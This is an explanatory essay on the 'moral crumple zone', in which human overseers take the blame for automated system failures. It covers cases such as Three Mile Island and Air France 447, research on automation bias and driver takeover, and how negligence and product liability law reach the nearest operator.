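# Legal liability of human overseers and the moral crumple zone

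## What is a moral crumple zone?

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it. The term is borrowed from cars, whose crumple zones fold up in a collision and absorb force that would otherwise reach the people inside. After an automated system fails, the press, the public or a court often blames the pilot, driver, clinician or technician who was closest to the failure, even if that person could have done little to prevent it.

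The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the concept in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after posting a first version of the article in April 2016. Elish applies the term to cases in which responsibility is "misattributed" to a person who had only "limited control" over what the machine did. The term deliberately reverses the comparison with a car, whose crumple zone protects the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the human nearest to it. Elish allows that this can happen by accident, through how engineers design a system and how journalists report its failure.

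The person in that position is usually an *overseer*, meaning anyone whose job is to monitor an automated system, approve its outputs or take over from it. A pilot watching an autopilot is an overseer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice. If the chatbot recommends the wrong medicine and the nurse misses the error, people blame the nurse. The paper adds that people were blamed for machine failures in this way before computers existed. Early factory machinery injured many workers, and factory owners and machine designers blamed the injuries on misuse. Designers only later adopted safeguards that forced a worker to take the safe step before the job could continue.

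### Three Mile Island, 1979

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor had two separate water circuits. Water in the primary circuit ran through the core and carried its heat to the secondary circuit, where the heat made steam for a turbine. If the primary water stops carrying heat away, the core melts.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, as Elish tells it, two maintenance workers were trying to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally cut off the flow of secondary water. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. Backup pumps started, but the water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. Meanwhile, a relief valve that had opened to let pressure out of the core jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators concluded that the system held too much water and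 shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium melted.

The operators did make the accident worse. The Kemeny Commission, appointed by President Carter, accepted in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) that the event would have stayed fairly insignificant if they had left the emergency cooling on. But the commission also described the control room they had to work in. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and there was no way to suppress the unimportant ones. No instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. The commission found that the panel light for the relief valve showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The plant's owners had installed that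 light after the same valve stuck open a year before.

Other people's earlier decisions also contributed to the accident. Elish notes that the clogged pipe had given trouble for weeks and that plant management chose not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. According to the Kemeny Commission, a senior engineer at the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had warned thirteen months before the meltdown that operators in an earlier accident had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. The commission concluded that inappropriate operator action was the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, but also that, given all the other deficiencies, an accident of this kind was "eventually inevitable". The US government's audit office (GAO) reached a similar view in *Three Mile Island*, its review of eight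 investigations, most of which blamed a combination of equipment, training, design and procedures.

Newspapers gave a quicker and simpler account. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish argues that the operators became the crumple zone, citing a handful of headlines, a passage from the Kemeny report and a 1999 television documentary. These sources show that the story of human error circulated and lasted, but not how many people believed it.

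### Air France 447, 2009

The second case involves an Airbus, on which the pilot's stick sends commands to a computer that moves the control surfaces. In the ordinary mode, called Normal Law, the computer overrides any command that would stall the aircraft by tilting the wings so steeply into the oncoming air that they lose lift. If the computer loses data it needs, the aircraft switches to Alternate Law, which lacks that protection.

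On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) recounts that the captain had left the cockpit and two copilots had the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The flight control system reacted "as designed", according to the Flight Safety Foundation, by rejecting the faulty data, and the autopilot disconnected.

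What followed took less than four and a half minutes. In Elish's reconstruction, one copilot pulled back on the stick and the nose rose. A synthetic voice warned of a stall. The remedy for a stall is to point the nose down, but he kept pulling up. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air reached 23 degrees, when it should have been about 3 and a stall occurs at 10. His colleague tried to take over, but the two sticks gave no physical feedback, and neither man knew what the other was doing. At 41 degrees the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct move set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the Atlantic, and everyone on board died.

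France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its *Final Report* (2012) three years later. AIN summarised the sequence as starting with the iced sensors and continuing with "inappropriate control inputs" from the crew. The bureau also named training and the aircraft's feedback to the pilots, but the American outlets that Elish quotes led with the pilots. One of them mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. This aircraft still had the old ones.

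She attributes this to more than careless journalism. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it hands control back to the pilot in the specified way, as it did here. No certificate covers how the autopilot interacts with a surprised, under-practised crew, so the crew was the only component left that could have malfunctioned. This is probably the most important step in the article, because it describes how blame can reach the operator without anyone acting in bad faith.

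The case has continued since Elish wrote about it. Investigating judges dismissed the charges against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but the companies still went to trial, and a lower court acquitted both in 2023. The court found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittals, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and imposed the maximum fine of €225,000 each (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

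The court set out its reasons in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), a list of the companies' faults. The cockpit display showed the crew no message explaining the source of the failure. Airbus had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident. It had classed the loss of airspeed data as "major" when it should have been "hazardous", and it was slow to tell airlines what it knew. Air France had trained its crews badly for this situation and had not taken seriously enough the icing incidents its crews reported in 2008 and 2009. The judges rejected the defence that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash.

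Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The court was more measured about the individual faults, finding that each contributed indirectly, though certainly, to the situation in which the deaths occurred. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to France's highest court, as did Air France, so the verdict may not stand. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that the president of the victims' association, whose son died in the crash, said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. The case suggests that a crumple zone can be undone, at least in court, though here it took 17 years.

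### The Therac-25, and when the pattern fails to appear

Elish does not think that every automated system has a moral crumple zone, and she gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This computerised radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine released radiation while the screen showed an error, as though no dose had been delivered. The technician would then give the dose again. The typing mistake might have been enough for people to blame the technician, but the *New York Times* ran a headline about a "Computer Mistake", and the lawsuits were brought against the manufacturer.

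Elish gives three reasons for the difference. The first is timing. A crumple zone tends to form in the first days after a spectacular event, before anyone knows much, but the Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Second, the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was that patients felt pain, while the crews at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 knew they were in trouble and visibly did the wrong thing. Third, the Therac-25 did not work as its designers intended, whereas she argues that the other two systems did.

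The last contrast is shakier than the others. A relief valve jammed at Three Mile Island, and the Kemeny Commission found that equipment failures had started the sequence. Elish seems to need only the weaker claim that the failed part was ordinary enough for people to expect the operators to cope with it. The Therac-25 is also a single counterexample that differs from the other cases in several respects at once, so the comparison suggests conditions for a crumple zone but doesn't show which of them matters most.

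### From public blame to legal liability

Elish refers to "moral and legal responsibilities" in her abstract, but she says the article is about cultural perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and that theories of legal liability are beyond its scope. Anyone who applies the concept to law therefore has to show how these perceptions affect legal outcomes. Elish suggests that press coverage and official accident reports may influence how formal institutions treat a case, and that people who already believe they are at fault may never assert their rights. Both are plausible, but she presents them as possibilities that still need testing.

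Public blame and legal liability can fall on different parties, so any link between them needs an argument. After Flight 447 crashed, the press blamed the pilots, but the appeal court convicted the companies. A legal rule can also put the burden on an operator without any public misperception. For example, a US aviation regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

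### Scapegoats, gaps, many hands and sinks

Of the ideas easily confused with the moral crumple zone, scapegoating is the closest. In the simplest case, someone picks a victim to escape blame, and the victim could be anyone. Elish insists that a moral crumple zone is more than this, because the system's structure determines in advance who will take the blame and what will be protected. A machine can also be a scapegoat. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes organisations that treat an algorithm's error rate as a fact of nature, although people chose to accept it, and then blame the algorithm for the harm. In these cases, the company is responsible and no operator is involved.

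The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for a result when many people contributed to it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996 and used the Therac-25 as an example, since everyone from programmers to executives had a part in it. The problem helps explain why accountability is lost, and Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone describes the next step, in which the operator takes the blame.

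In a *responsibility gap*, there is no one whom we can fairly blame for a harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create such gaps, because they may behave in ways that neither their maker nor their operator could predict or control. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on swarms of machines in disaster response, gives an example of a responsibility gap and one of a moral crumple zone. In the first, the system misses a casualty and no designer, operator or commander can be held to account. In the second, an operator takes the blame for approving a triage category that they had no means to check.

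If Matthias is right, moving the blame from the overseer to the manufacturer replaces one unfair target with another. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) disagree and argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions somewhere in the system's life, however hard they are to find. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits their view better, since calling responsibility "misattributed" suggests that it belonged elsewhere.

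Porter and colleagues also distinguish the moral crumple zone from its legal counterpart, the *liability sink*. The nearest human is often the easiest person to sue, so a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from an AI tool may bear all the liability for it, even though the tool was at fault. The two do not always occur together. If a hospital pays the damages, the doctor may escape liability and still lose her reputation.

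### What "misattributed" takes for granted

Judging that blame has gone to the wrong person requires a standard for where it should have gone. Elish implicitly assumes that responsibility should match control. Porter and colleagues give a fuller version, in which a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of some standard of care. Writing about military operators in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, Devitt (2022) adds that ignorance excuses people unless they brought it on themselves.

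*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) quantifies one version of the standard, in which operators are responsible to the extent that their own contribution changes the outcome. In its control-room example, the alarm system detects faults so much better than the operator that a rational operator would always obey it. Such an operator contributes nothing of their own, so their causal responsibility is zero.

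However, limited control alone does not quite fit Elish's own cases. The operators at Three Mile Island overrode the automatic system, and the copilots of Flight 447 were flying the aircraft by hand, so in the narrow sense both crews had a great deal of control at the decisive moment. They lacked accurate information, or the training to use it. The concept therefore needs the knowledge condition at least as much as the control condition, and "limited control" in the definition has to mean something like *limited ability to use one's control well*. That ability is a matter of degree, and a critic could fairly reply that recovering from a stall is a basic skill that a professional pilot should have.

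An operator can be at fault and still be blamed too much. Porter and colleagues say that the woman supervising the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was negligent, but that she alone carried criminal liability for a crash to which engineering failures also contributed. *What's my role?* (2024) also treats her as blameworthy, while noting that Uber failed to monitor her attention. An overseer who did something wrong can therefore still be a crumple zone, and showing that the system was badly designed doesn't clear her of fault. Kroll and colleagues use the term more loosely, for operators who absorb the blame for a wider failure whether or not they could have prevented it. Used this way, the term implies that blame is concentrated on one person but leaves open how much of it she deserves.

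### Terms for automation and liability

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. People make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. They make a *commission error* when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine despite better information being available, as when a doctor prescribes the dose on the screen even though the patient's chart shows it is too high.

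The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation for cars, from 0 to 5. Levels 2 and 3 matter most for blame. At Level 2, *partial automation*, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, *conditional automation*, the car drives itself in set conditions and prompts the human to take over when it reaches its limits. The Level 2 driver is an overseer for the whole journey, while the Level 3 driver has to become one at short notice. A *safety operator* is an employee who sits in a test vehicle to supervise its automated driving system.

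*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Porter and colleagues list its elements in common-law countries such as England and the United States. The defendant must have owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must be of a kind the duty covers. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence. Where several parties were careless, many courts divide responsibility among them by percentage, which is called *comparative fault*.

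*Product liability* makes a manufacturer or seller liable for harm caused by a defective product. The defect may be in how a particular item was made, in the design, or in the warnings. Under strict product liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. This is the main legal route by which responsibility can shift from an overseer to the people who designed the system.

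*Criminal negligence* is carelessness that the state punishes. Most serious crimes require intention, knowledge or recklessness. Devitt distinguishes recklessness, in which a person foresees the harm and does nothing to prevent it, from negligence, in which she does not consider it. Where negligence is enough for a crime, common-law courts usually require a gross departure from ordinary care, which is more than a civil claim would need. The French offence in the Flight 447 case covers deaths caused by clumsiness, inattention, negligence or a breach of a legal duty of care, and both companies and individuals can commit it. An employer or insurer can pay civil damages on an overseer's behalf, but an overseer convicted of a crime must serve any sentence herself.

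## Can a supervisor catch a machine's rare failures?

Whether an overseer deserves blame depends partly on what an ordinary, competent person can do in that position. This also limits what the threat of liability can achieve, because a penalty only works on behaviour that people can change. Overseers face three main obstacles. Attention fades during a long watch, people lose track of what is happening around them, and regaining control takes time.

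### How long a driver waits for a failure

Suppose that once every 10,000 miles, a partially automated car makes an error that will cause a crash unless the driver steps in. At 60 mph, the driver would watch for about 167 hours between errors. Someone who drives an hour a day would take five and a half months to drive that long.

One serious error per 167 hours is an average. If errors occur at random, the chance of meeting none in *t* hours is e^(−t/167), which is 74% for the first 50 hours and 37% for the first 167. Most drivers would therefore see no serious mistake in their first 50 hours, and they would reasonably come to trust the car.

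Current systems may fail more often than this. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) quotes Guy Mangiamele, director of the vehicle-testing firm AMCI Testing, as saying that "maybe it will take 500 miles or 1,000 miles" before Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, gets something wrong. At 60 mph, that is about 8 to 17 hours of driving. This was a rough estimate, and he did not say that every such mistake would cause a crash.

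A more reliable machine can make each failure harder to catch and still make the car safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes a critical error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in ten, causing one crash per 10,000 miles. The manufacturer then reduces errors to one per 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses half of them. Crashes fall by half, to one per 20,000 miles, even though she is five times as likely to miss any given error.

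### Attention during a long watch

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detecting rare events as a monitoring task goes on. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) connect it to drivers having too little to do. Drivers who move from steering to watching become less engaged and react more slowly. Monotony can also make people sleepy, which researchers call passive fatigue. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) used 20 minutes of uneventful automated driving to create the conditions for passive fatigue.

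Rare failures are hard to catch even when people only have to watch for a short time. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviews laboratory experiments on this in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). When half of the road scenes contained a hazard, people could detect it with 80% accuracy from less than half a second of video. In a separate experiment, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw them briefly missed 57% of the hazards. Watching a brief video is very different from driving, but a hazard in 1% of scenes is far more frequent than an error every 167 hours.

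Drivers also change their habits as they get used to a system. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, researchers followed 29 people who drove with Volvo's Pilot Assist for four weeks. In the last two weeks, the drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with the system on than when driving manually. Two of the three groups got worse over the month, and the third was highly distracted from the start. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which ran the study, concluded in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the technology was linked to more distraction in all three groups. Part of that link may exist because drivers switched the system on when they wanted to do something else.

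### The simulated flight study

In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how an automated aid changes what people notice. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events, about one every 40 seconds.

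Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong directive on another six, so it was right 94% of the time on each measure. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and the map were always correct.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that the aid failed to announce. The unaided students, who received no announcements, missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. (The report's discussion section gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, which doesn't match the reported average.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

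The vigilance decrement can't explain this difference, because both groups did the same tasks for the same 67 minutes. The aided students seem to have partly stopped checking. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though this correlation could have more than one explanation.

Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the gap between the groups should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Yet the aided students did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong.

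An organisation that counts every error would be right to keep an automated aid that reduces errors overall, even if its users miss some problems that unaided people nearly always notice. An accident inquiry, however, looks only at the occasions when something went wrong. It would be tempted to conclude that the person who missed the problem was careless, though she may well have made fewer mistakes overall than an unaided colleague. If a court takes the unaided person as its standard of reasonable care, it will fault overseers for an effect of the aid that their employer gave them.

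The totals also suggest that the students were a weak safeguard. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, and the students using it scored 88.67. They corrected nearly half of its mistakes but added almost as many new ones on events where it had been right.

Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify every directive did not help, nor did displaying "Verify" with each one. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed fewer wrong directives, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. So an employer can't assume that adding a second reviewer, or requiring staff to check the output, will catch more errors.

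The participants were students working for course credit and had little at stake. Experiments that hold people accountable for their performance are a better test of whether incentives help. But Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted among professional pilots working in pairs.

### Looking at the hazard without reacting

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Driving by hand helps maintain it, because drivers use their gaze to guide their steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that this link between gaze and steering breaks down when the car steers itself. According to the research summarised in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at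 the places that matter for safety.

People can even lose track of whether the machine is on. The American football coach Kyle Shanahan had used Full Self-Driving for years when he bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly believing the system was on. Carscoops reports that his car veered into oncoming traffic and that he took full responsibility.

Making drivers watch the road and hold the wheel does not ensure that they catch a machine's rare failures. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this on a track. The researchers worked for Volvo Cars, which gives their results some extra weight because a carmaker has little to gain from showing that drivers are poor supervisors. Seventy-six people spent 30 minutes supervising a car that drove itself very reliably behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front then swerved out of the lane to reveal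 either a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car, and the test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed recordings of the same drivers. The object came fully into view about three seconds before impact. Thirty of the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, which made no difference to how they responded. The researchers had told all the drivers to supervise continuously and had mentioned objects in the lane as something they would have to handle, but 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

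Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed, but the researchers asked about trust after the event, so some drivers may have reported high trust to explain the crash. Of those who crashed, 70% had paid relatively little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. The experiment shows that a substantial minority of instructed drivers can fail at supervision while doing everything that a hands-on, eyes-on rule requires. It doesn't show that supervision is impossible, since most participants avoided the object.

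Better design may help supervisors catch rare failures. Liu and He (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied 48 people in a simulator where the automation missed a hazard and gave no warning (a *silent failure*). They tested displays that projected extra information into the driver's view, and their analysis suggests that such displays improve takeovers by improving situation awareness. If so, the manufacturer's choice of display partly determines what we can expect of an overseer.

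These experiments make failures much more common than they are in a good car on a real road. In the study by George and colleagues, the automation failed in every automated trial, and each trial lasted under two minutes. Victor's drivers waited 30 minutes for a failure. A laboratory can't easily have people wait 167 hours. The experiments therefore probably overstate how ready an experienced driver would be, though real danger may sharpen attention in a way a simulator can't.

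### The seconds needed to regain control

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier study in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. At 60 mph, a car would travel about 170 feet in the shortest of those times and over 2,200 feet in the longest. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies, which found that the time depends on things like urgency, how the car alerts the driver and what else the driver is doing. Because the time varies in these ways, there is no single number of seconds that a reasonable driver needs.

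A Level 3 car at least asks the driver to take over. In the simulator study *Highly automated driving*, drivers had eight seconds to respond, much less than the slowest drivers took in the non-urgent study. Tests can also understate how long drivers need. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested people in real vehicles and warns that its times are on the short side because the participants were young, experienced and highly attentive. A quick response may also be a poor one, because a driver can grab the wheel before working out what the surrounding traffic is doing.

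In a Level 2 car there may be no request to take over, because the system can't report a hazard it has missed. The driver has to notice the problem herself before she can respond. Wang and Zhou have the largest set of evidence on what happens next, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They analysed 6,206 of these in detail, leaving out cases where the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

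In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before. Braking takes time to work, so the danger often peaks after the human is officially in control. An investigator who sees only that the driver was in charge at the moment of a crash could easily miss this.

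Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of these conflicts ended within five seconds, so drivers evidently do rescue many situations. But their data contain only takeovers and exclude failures that the driver never noticed, so no one can use them to calculate what share of failures drivers miss.

### When the overseer had time to act

Some failures leave enough time to intervene, and an overseer who was doing something else during that time has a much weaker excuse. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in early 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E, running in hands-free Level 2 mode, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph.

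In San Antonio, Texas, the driver had a clear view of the stopped car for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. His car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the impact. In the last five seconds he looked ahead for at most one second, or 0.4 seconds by the investigators' more detailed figure. A driver ahead of him had seen the stopped car and changed lanes. The investigators concluded that the driver who crashed had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it.

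The driver in Philadelphia had less time to respond, about five seconds at her speed, and possibly less if a car in front blocked her view. She would have had nearly eight seconds at the 45 mph limit. But the NTSB attributed her failure to respond to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by her phone. Her estimated blood alcohol was about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired.

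The threat of a penalty can plausibly discourage people from drinking before a drive or picking up a phone, because those are decisions. A driver whose attention drifts after half an hour of nothing happening hasn't made a decision in the same sense. This distinction is sound but hard to apply. The San Antonio driver was looking at the car's built-in screen for directions to a charging station, and the car's monitoring camera classed him as attentive throughout the last five seconds. The NTSB attributed his disengagement to overreliance on the automation, the kind of habit that the Volvo field trial suggests can grow with use.

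Ample time isn't always enough, either. The crew of Flight 447 had more than four minutes to respond but did not understand what the aircraft was doing. A stronger fear of liability might have kept the San Antonio driver from looking at the screen. It seems less likely to have helped the drivers on Volvo's test track, who were already looking at the object and believed the car would handle it.

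## How do liability rules reach the nearest operator?

Suppose an automated delivery van hits a cyclist. The software classified the cyclist as a shadow and gave no warning. The safety operator in the driver's seat looked up a second too late because she was logging a delivery on a tablet. She works for a staffing agency, which supplied her to the delivery company that runs the van. A separate manufacturer made the driving system. The cyclist could sue the operator, the agency, the delivery company and the manufacturer, but she would have to prove something different against each.

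### The claim against the operator

The claim against the operator is for negligence. Duty is rarely disputed, since anyone in charge of a vehicle owes a duty of care to other road users. Breach is harder to establish, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have done in the operator's position.

American courts often assess breach with the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* explains that under this formula, a person is negligent if she skips a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking one machine output costs $5 of an overseer's time, that one output in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, and that each such error causes $200,000 of harm. The expected loss is $20 per output, so skipping the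 $5 check looks negligent.

That calculation assumes that the check catches every error. If overseers catch only one error in five, each check prevents $4 of expected harm and costs $5, so skipping it is no longer negligent. Evidence about how well people supervise machines therefore bears on breach. Htin takes the extreme case of a hospital that buys a tool because it detects patterns that doctors can't see. No amount of effort would let a doctor verify such a pattern. Htin worries that courts, unsure what the overseer could have done, will infer from the accident that she must have skipped a precaution.

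Courts also hold people to a standard that nobody meets all the time. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, the law professor Andrew Selbst (2020) discusses what tort scholars call "pockets of strict liability", in which negligence law makes people pay for harm they could not have avoided. For example, every driver has momentary lapses of attention, but a driver whose lapse causes a crash is still negligent. Selbst argues that people tolerate this because such cases are exceptional, and that supervising a machine may make them routine.

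The cyclist must also prove causation and foreseeability. She has to show that an attentive operator would have avoided the crash, which could be difficult if the operator had only a second or two to react. The operator is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the crash was unforeseeable. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and a collision is the obvious risk of not watching the road, even if the operator could not have predicted this particular software error.

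### The claims against the companies

The staffing agency may be vicariously liable for the operator's negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. When one company lends a worker to another, courts usually look at who controlled the work, so the delivery company might be liable instead. Either way, the cyclist first has to prove that the operator was negligent, even if the employer ends up paying the damages.

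The delivery company may also have been careless. It gave the operator a tablet to fill in while she was supposed to watch the road, and it may have set shifts too long for anyone to stay alert. A claim on this basis doesn't depend on her negligence, but it requires evidence about how the company makes its decisions.

The manufacturer faces product liability. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, and this category rarely fits software because every copy is the same. Selbst explains that courts judge a design by one of two tests. Under the *risk-utility test*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. Under the *consumer expectations test*, it is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Courts judge warnings by a separate cost-benefit test.

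To satisfy these tests, a manufacturer must do more than tell people to pay attention. The law professor Mark Geistfeld told NYU Law in 2022 that carmakers must also design cars to account for the complacency that driver assistance produces, for example by using cameras to detect when a driver looks away. If both the warning and the design are adequate, the carmaker generally isn't liable. Geistfeld added that advertising can change the result under the consumer expectations test because it affects what buyers think the car can do.

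The manufacturer will naturally reply that the operator caused the crash. Under the doctrine of *superseding cause*, someone else's later act can release an earlier wrongdoer from liability if the act was extraordinary enough. Supervisors often stop paying attention, both in experiments and on the road, so a lapse is hardly extraordinary. Foreseeable carelessness usually doesn't release the earlier wrongdoer, so this defence should be weak against a well-prepared claimant. Juries can also divide the blame between a driver and a carmaker, as one did in Benavides v. Tesla in 2025.

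### Why the operator is the easiest target

In principle, the cyclist has good claims against all four defendants. The practical difference is how hard each claim is to prove. The operator's lapse was the last human act before the crash, and a cabin camera probably recorded it. A jury can understand the case against her from a short video and her job description, which requires her to watch the road.

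Proving a design defect is much harder. Selbst writes that the claimant must show that the crash resulted from a software decision the maker should have anticipated and tested for. A modern car can contain more than 100 million lines of code, and the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. The claimant needs experts to interpret it and, under the risk-utility test, to describe a better design. She also can't rely on hindsight, since a manufacturer can't test every possible road scene and the one that led to the crash is obvious only afterwards.

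Recording more data doesn't necessarily correct this imbalance. Selbst cites research on hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. The systems give so many warnings that doctors begin to ignore them or switch them off, and the software records each time they do. A claimant can use that record against a doctor straight away. To use it against the software's maker, she would have to show that the warnings were excessive and that a better threshold was available.

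The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets courts presume a defect or causation where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says EU countries must adopt the directive by 9 December 2026.

### How documents make supervision the operator's job

Manuals and terms of use describe who is supposed to prevent accidents. Tesla's website, as NYU Law quoted it in 2022, stated for buyers of its Autopilot system that "the driver is still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car." In a lawsuit, the manufacturer can use such a sentence to argue that its warnings were adequate, and as evidence that the driver knew what she had to do. If she did something else, the manufacturer can call it misuse.

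Contracts can also shift losses between companies. A software supplier may cap its liability to the hospital or delivery company that buys its product. The law professor Tschider argues that such limits distance AI companies from the harm their products cause and make injured people less likely to recover damages. A contract between two companies doesn't normally bind an injured cyclist, but it can leave the deployer and its employees easier to sue than the supplier.

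Regulators assign supervision too. The EU AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that the human overseers can then face liability claims.

### The pilot in command

Aviation rules have held the pilot responsible for decades. In the US, 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the other operating rules as far as necessary. A companion rule for airlines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the pilot "full control and authority" over the aircraft.

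The rule still applies when the autopilot is flying. It gives the pilot authority as well as responsibility, which makes it easier to defend than a rule that gives an overseer duties but no authority to stop anything. But the right to overrule an autopilot is of little use to a pilot who doesn't know it has failed.

Certification reinforces the rule. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) describes federal guidance from 2011 under which an autopilot's design must allow for a delay before the pilot begins to correct a malfunction. The delay is three seconds in climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres and approach. It doesn't include the time the pilot takes to recognise the malfunction. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported either number.

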